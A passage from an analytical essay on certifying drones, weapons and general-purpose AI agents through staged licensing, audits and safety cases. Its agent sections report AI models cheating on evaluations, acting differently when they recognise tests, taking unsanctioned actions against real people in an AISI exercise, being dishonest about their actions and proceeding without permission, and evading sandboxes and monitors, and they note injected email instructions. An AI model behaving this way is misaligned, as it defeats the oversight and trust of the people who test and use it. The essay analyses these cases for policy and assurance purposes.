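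For example, a safety case might assume that people are present at no more than one in 1,000 of a drone's emergency landings. In 2,000 landings, the developer would then expect at most two such cases on average. If there have been six, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of six or more would be at most about 1.7% if the assumption were true. The developer can then find every claim that relied on the assumption and suspend the uses those claims supported, perhaps flights over parks. Flights over farmland could continue if their safety argument did not depend on the assumption.

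This applies Rushby's idea of monitoring the assumptions in a safety case to the records of a whole fleet. It can reveal problems too rare for any one drone to detect.

Recertification also requires someone to decide which changes matter. A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids duplicated work, but the risk may not be apparent until somebody has done the review. Waymo's update to how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, for example, did not look like a change to how they treated school buses. Tate and colleagues also warn that changing a requirement takes effort both to alter the system and to license the altered version.

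### What an examination can predict

One objection to licensing is that a driving test works because of what examiners already know about people. By the arithmetic used for self-driving cars, 15 miles without a serious mistake shows only that a candidate makes fewer than about one every five miles, and a driver who made them that often would be terrible. Examiners can conclude more because people have similar eyes, reflexes and fear of injury. They don't need to check that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a red coat.

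A machine may not generalise as human candidates do. It might detect pedestrians wearing either of the coats used in the examination but miss one carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Its errors depend on its sensors, training data and software, so experience with human candidates is little help in deciding which situations an examiner can leave out.

Machines do have one advantage, because copies of the same frozen model are much more alike than two people are. If a thousand drones run identical software on identical hardware, an examiner can learn a great deal about the others by testing one. This helps predict how another copy will behave in the tested situation, but not how any of them will behave in a new one.

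Supporters of licensing in stages can accept the objection, because restrictions limit the harm from faults the first examination misses while operating evidence accumulates. Suppose an unknown fault causes an accident once in 1,000 flight hours, each drone flies ten hours a week, and engineers need four weeks after the first accident to find the fault. In those four weeks, a fleet of 1,000 drones would have about 40 more accidents, while a trial fleet of 20 would have about one.

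The reply is convincing for frequent faults but much less so for rare ones. If the fault caused an accident once in 100,000 hours, the trial fleet would operate for almost ten years on average before having one. The authority would probably have widened the licence long before then, and the full fleet would have an accident about every ten weeks.

The reply is even weaker when the system faces an opponent. Few armies would spend much to defeat 20 experimental drones, but many would to defeat a fleet of thousands. An army might also find a countermeasure early and keep it secret until the drones became important. A good record from a limited trial could therefore mean that the drone is hard to defeat, or only that nobody has seriously tried yet.

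### Who is exposed in the early stages

The people who take the first doses in a drug trial have agreed to take part, know the main risks and can leave. A test range or a closed industrial site offers similar protection, because the developer can control who enters. Once a system operates in public, the people around it are exposed to its risks without having agreed to them.

The later stages of weapons testing may take place in war. Project Agincourt's leaders wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat provides evidence about real opponents that no exercise can match, but it also puts at risk the soldiers who depend on the weapon and any civilians nearby. The directive requires officials to check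 before development that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, but those people have no say in whether the weapon is tested in combat.

Waiting for more evidence can also expose people to harm. The September memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, and allows interim or time-limited approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk. The case for early approval is strong when troops are already under drone attack, especially as the system's targets are machines. It is weaker for an autonomous weapon that attacks people, since a mistaken target could be a civilian.

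Injuries to soldiers are also more likely to appear in the evidence than injuries to civilians. An army will usually know if one of its own drones crashes or injures its operator, but it may never learn who was in a building that the drone hit by mistake, particularly in territory the army does not control. A licensing authority that relied on the army's records could then widen the weapon's permissions based on a failure rate that left those people out.

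## General-purpose AI agents

A staged licence for a drone can list the missions and places it covers because somebody knows what the drone is for, but nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose AI agent. The agent combines a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, with software that lets the model take actions on a computer. A company might use the same agent to check invoices and repair its website on the same day.

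The developer may forbid some uses, such as helping to make weapons, but a list of forbidden uses does not describe the files, websites and instructions that the agent will encounter, as an operational design domain would. An assessor therefore has no declared conditions for judging whether the test cases are complete or representative, a judgment that EASA would require for a camera that finds runways.

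### How a frozen model adapts

The language model inside an agent usually keeps the same parameters between tasks, but its output depends on its context, the text it receives at each step. The context begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model then writes a next step, such as a request to open a file. The surrounding software opens the file, adds its contents to the context, and runs the model again. By the hundredth step, most of the context may be material that no tester has seen.

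Many agents save notes and load them into later contexts, which carries this adaptation from one task to the next. Suppose a manager rejects an expense claim because a receipt is missing, and the agent saves the note "find missing receipts before submitting". The note helps at first, but later leads the agent to search a colleague's private mailbox for a receipt. The agent's behaviour has changed because of what it encountered in use, even though nobody retrained the model.

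An agent's tools can also change after testing. Other companies update the search engines and databases it uses, often without notice. Many agents can write and run their own programs, which gives them tools that did not exist during testing.

A system's output was written earlier as *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* stands for the conditions it meets and *θ* for its parameters. An agent's output is closer to *f*(*x*, *m*, *θ*), where *m* is everything the agent has accumulated in its context and memory. Even when *θ* is frozen, *m* can still change in response to *x*, so certifying an agent poses the same problem as certifying a controller that learns in flight.

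Testers cannot cover the possible values of *m*. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments, a note only 100 fragments long can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too numerous to test. A mathematical bound covered the gaps between the fuel-measurement network's test points because nearby sensor readings mean nearly the same thing. That reasoning doesn't apply to notes, since adding the word "not" can reverse a note's meaning.

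One advantage of adaptation through text over retraining is that people can read the text. An engineer can find the note about receipts and delete it, but could not find the same lesson among retrained weights. A company can also wipe the memory before each task, though the agent then loses anything useful it had learned. A regulator would still have to decide when a changed memory makes a different system, and it is unclear whether saved notes count as learning under the EU AI Act's rule for systems that keep learning after sale.

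### When the model recognises a test

Testers usually assume that a system will behave in a test as it would under the same conditions in use. Volkswagen engineers violated this assumption by programming diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected an official test. A language model may behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, since a test can contain clues such as invented company names or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

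A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a share *p* of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises a share *a* of its tests. Testers will then measure a failure rate of

(1 − *a*) × *p*

If *a*, the share of tests the agent recognises, is 20.6%, certifiers will measure about 79% of the true violation rate, an error many could tolerate. If *a* is 95%, they will measure only 5% of it. By the arithmetic used earlier for test miles, 3,000 tests without a violation rule out rates worse than one in 1,000. If the agent recognised 95% of those tests, only 150 would provide any information, and they would rule out only rates worse than one in 50.

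This is a worst case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave the same. But testers cannot correct for *a*, because they do not know it. They can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but not how often it responds to the clues without mentioning them. The rise within a single training run also suggests that a figure measured on one version may not hold for the next.

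### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts.

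| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The most relevant figure depends on the question. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. An assessor who wants to know what the model could do for a criminal might count some of it as success, because getting around an obstacle is a skill. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a customer might see a different rate.

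METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgment relied heavily on prior evidence, as do judgments about flight computers that must almost never fail.

The model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected it and shared information about it. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A certifier would usually count a clean record at least weakly in a system's favour, but here it could mean either that the developer has fixed the fault or that the model hides it better. According to METR, telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

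### A test that reached real people

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests, and they come closer to demonstration in the strict sense, but they can also cause harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them live internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters to measure their maximum capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

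The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. It acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. Nine runs without such an action rule out only rates above 28% at 95% confidence, so this is little evidence that those models were safer.

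Even the 21% is not a reliable failure rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and other material online, and later agents found and used them. The internet served as a shared memory that wiping the agents' own notes would not have cleared.

AISI also warns against applying the results to ordinary use. It tested the models in configurations that the public cannot get. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also went outside the rules in runs where they had what they needed. AISI cannot yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. The evidence therefore shows that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

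The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag it until 28 July. Staff then contained it within about an hour. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is now restricting access and adding monitors that can block actions during a test. These precautions are needed, but a restricted network is less like the one where customers will use the agent, and it may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

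### A release that OpenAI stopped

Tests with these weaknesses can still find serious faults. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal tests. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems gave two reasons: the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission.

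If a model tends to behave better when it recognises a test, evaluation awareness makes a failure like this one more convincing, although it would make a pass less so. OpenAI could also compare the new model with the previous one, which is easier than establishing how often either would misbehave in use.

OpenAI's decision to stop the release shows that a developer will sometimes act on bad test results even when doing so hurts its own interests. But OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, much as NASA does for its own probes. One stopped release is also not enough to estimate how many faults the tests miss in models that pass.

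### What the new American measures assess

The ISO definition of certification covers processes and persons as well as products, so an authority can certify a process or a person without certifying the agent itself. The main American measures of 2026 assess either the developer's procedures or the auditor.

| Measure | What it assesses | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The auditor's expertise and independence | Binding on the state agency, but auditors apply by choice and developers need not use them |
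| California AB 1405 | The auditor's registration and conduct | Yes, for anyone offering the audits it covers, from January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's procedures | Yes, for large developers, with audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | The developer's controls | No |

California's governor approved both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the law, designation is not a state endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from a system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence, which gives developers some reason to get one.

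The law defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. A designated organisation could also test the model itself, but SB 813 does not require it to. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and bars unregistered ones from conducting covered audits, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It also bars registered auditors from taking on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

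Auditors may find it hard to be independent of the companies they assess. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an auditor depends operationally on the company it assesses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR later investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator McNerney's office, the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions, but cautions the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

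Illinois has the strongest of these measures. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, though $3 million is only 0.6% of the revenue threshold.

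The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. Because the company writes its own framework, it might pass the audit by following an undemanding one. The law also requires a report before the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to LegiScan's summary of the enrolled bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). An agent that has accumulated six months of notes presumably still runs on an unmodified model, so it would not trigger a new report.

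Developers in Illinois must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These reports could help regulators learn about faults that testing missed.

President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no testing method. Two companies could therefore both report successful audits that measured different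 things. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi, and it might fill that gap.

Assessing a developer's procedures is a reasonable part of certification. The UN rules for automated cars require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, but they also require tests of the vehicle and a safety case. An audit of procedures alone is evidence that an agent is safe only if following those procedures reliably produces safe agents, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

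### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety cases apply the assurance cases used in other industries to AI models. Each one covers deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). For a general-purpose agent, this context is unspecified. It is easier to specify during training, when the developer controls the computers, the network and the tools.

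On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls the full safety case an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers may not expect.

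The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the guidelines. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and monitor the agents live, with systems that can pause a run automatically. They would also track evaluation awareness and set the levels at which it would block further progress. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to write it while misbehaving. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the model's later use.

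A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot cause harm outside its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sandbox fails to contain one serious escape attempt in 1,000 and a monitor misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 100,000 will get out unnoticed. But a model capable enough to get through the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get through, one in 2,000 will get out unnoticed, which is 50 times as many. Separately written versions of a program can have the same weakness, so a safety case would need evidence about how often the protections fail together.

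OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These stages resemble those of a licence, except that OpenAI itself decides whether its models pass. It considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for now, and it has its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find gaps in the containment.

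Around the start of December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open who would enforce this and what role governments would have. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools or memory, so an agent with access to a bank account would get the same score as one without.

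### Limiting what an agent may do

A buyer can recover something like an operational design domain by restricting the agent's permissions. For example, software outside the model could let an agent pay known suppliers up to £500 and block every other payment. As in runtime assurance, this limit holds whatever the model has read or remembered, as long as the agent cannot change the software that enforces it. Refusing a payment is usually a safe fallback, though stopping halfway through moving a database may not be.

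Assessors need to consider permissions in combination. An agent that only reads outside email may be safe, and an agent that only pays suppliers may be too, but an agent that does both might obey a payment instruction hidden in an email. Twenty permissions produce 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so testing every combination would bring back the problem that the restrictions were meant to solve.

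The main objection to narrowing the permitted uses is that it gives up the generality people buy agents for. A company buys an agent partly because it cannot list next year's tasks. If it needed a separate approval for every task, it might do better with 20 ordinary programs, because an assessor could check each one against its own requirements.

This objection is convincing against a list of approved tasks, but less so against limits on consequential actions. An agent could read, analyse and draft almost anything while needing a person's approval to pay, delete, publish or contact strangers. In AISI's tests, the agents had internet access so they could download tools. A short list of permitted download sites would have allowed this and still left them free to choose how to solve the challenge.

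However, if an agent asks for human approval 300 times a day, reviewing the requests at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for weeks may stop reading them. Some of the most valuable tasks, such as negotiating with suppliers, also consist mostly of actions that a cautious buyer would restrict, so generality and assurance do conflict for those tasks.

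A buyer could widen an agent's permissions as evidence accumulates. Six months of correctly paid invoices would be a good reason to raise the agent's payment limit. They would be much weaker evidence about how it would negotiate a contract, or how it would handle invoices after its developer replaced the model.
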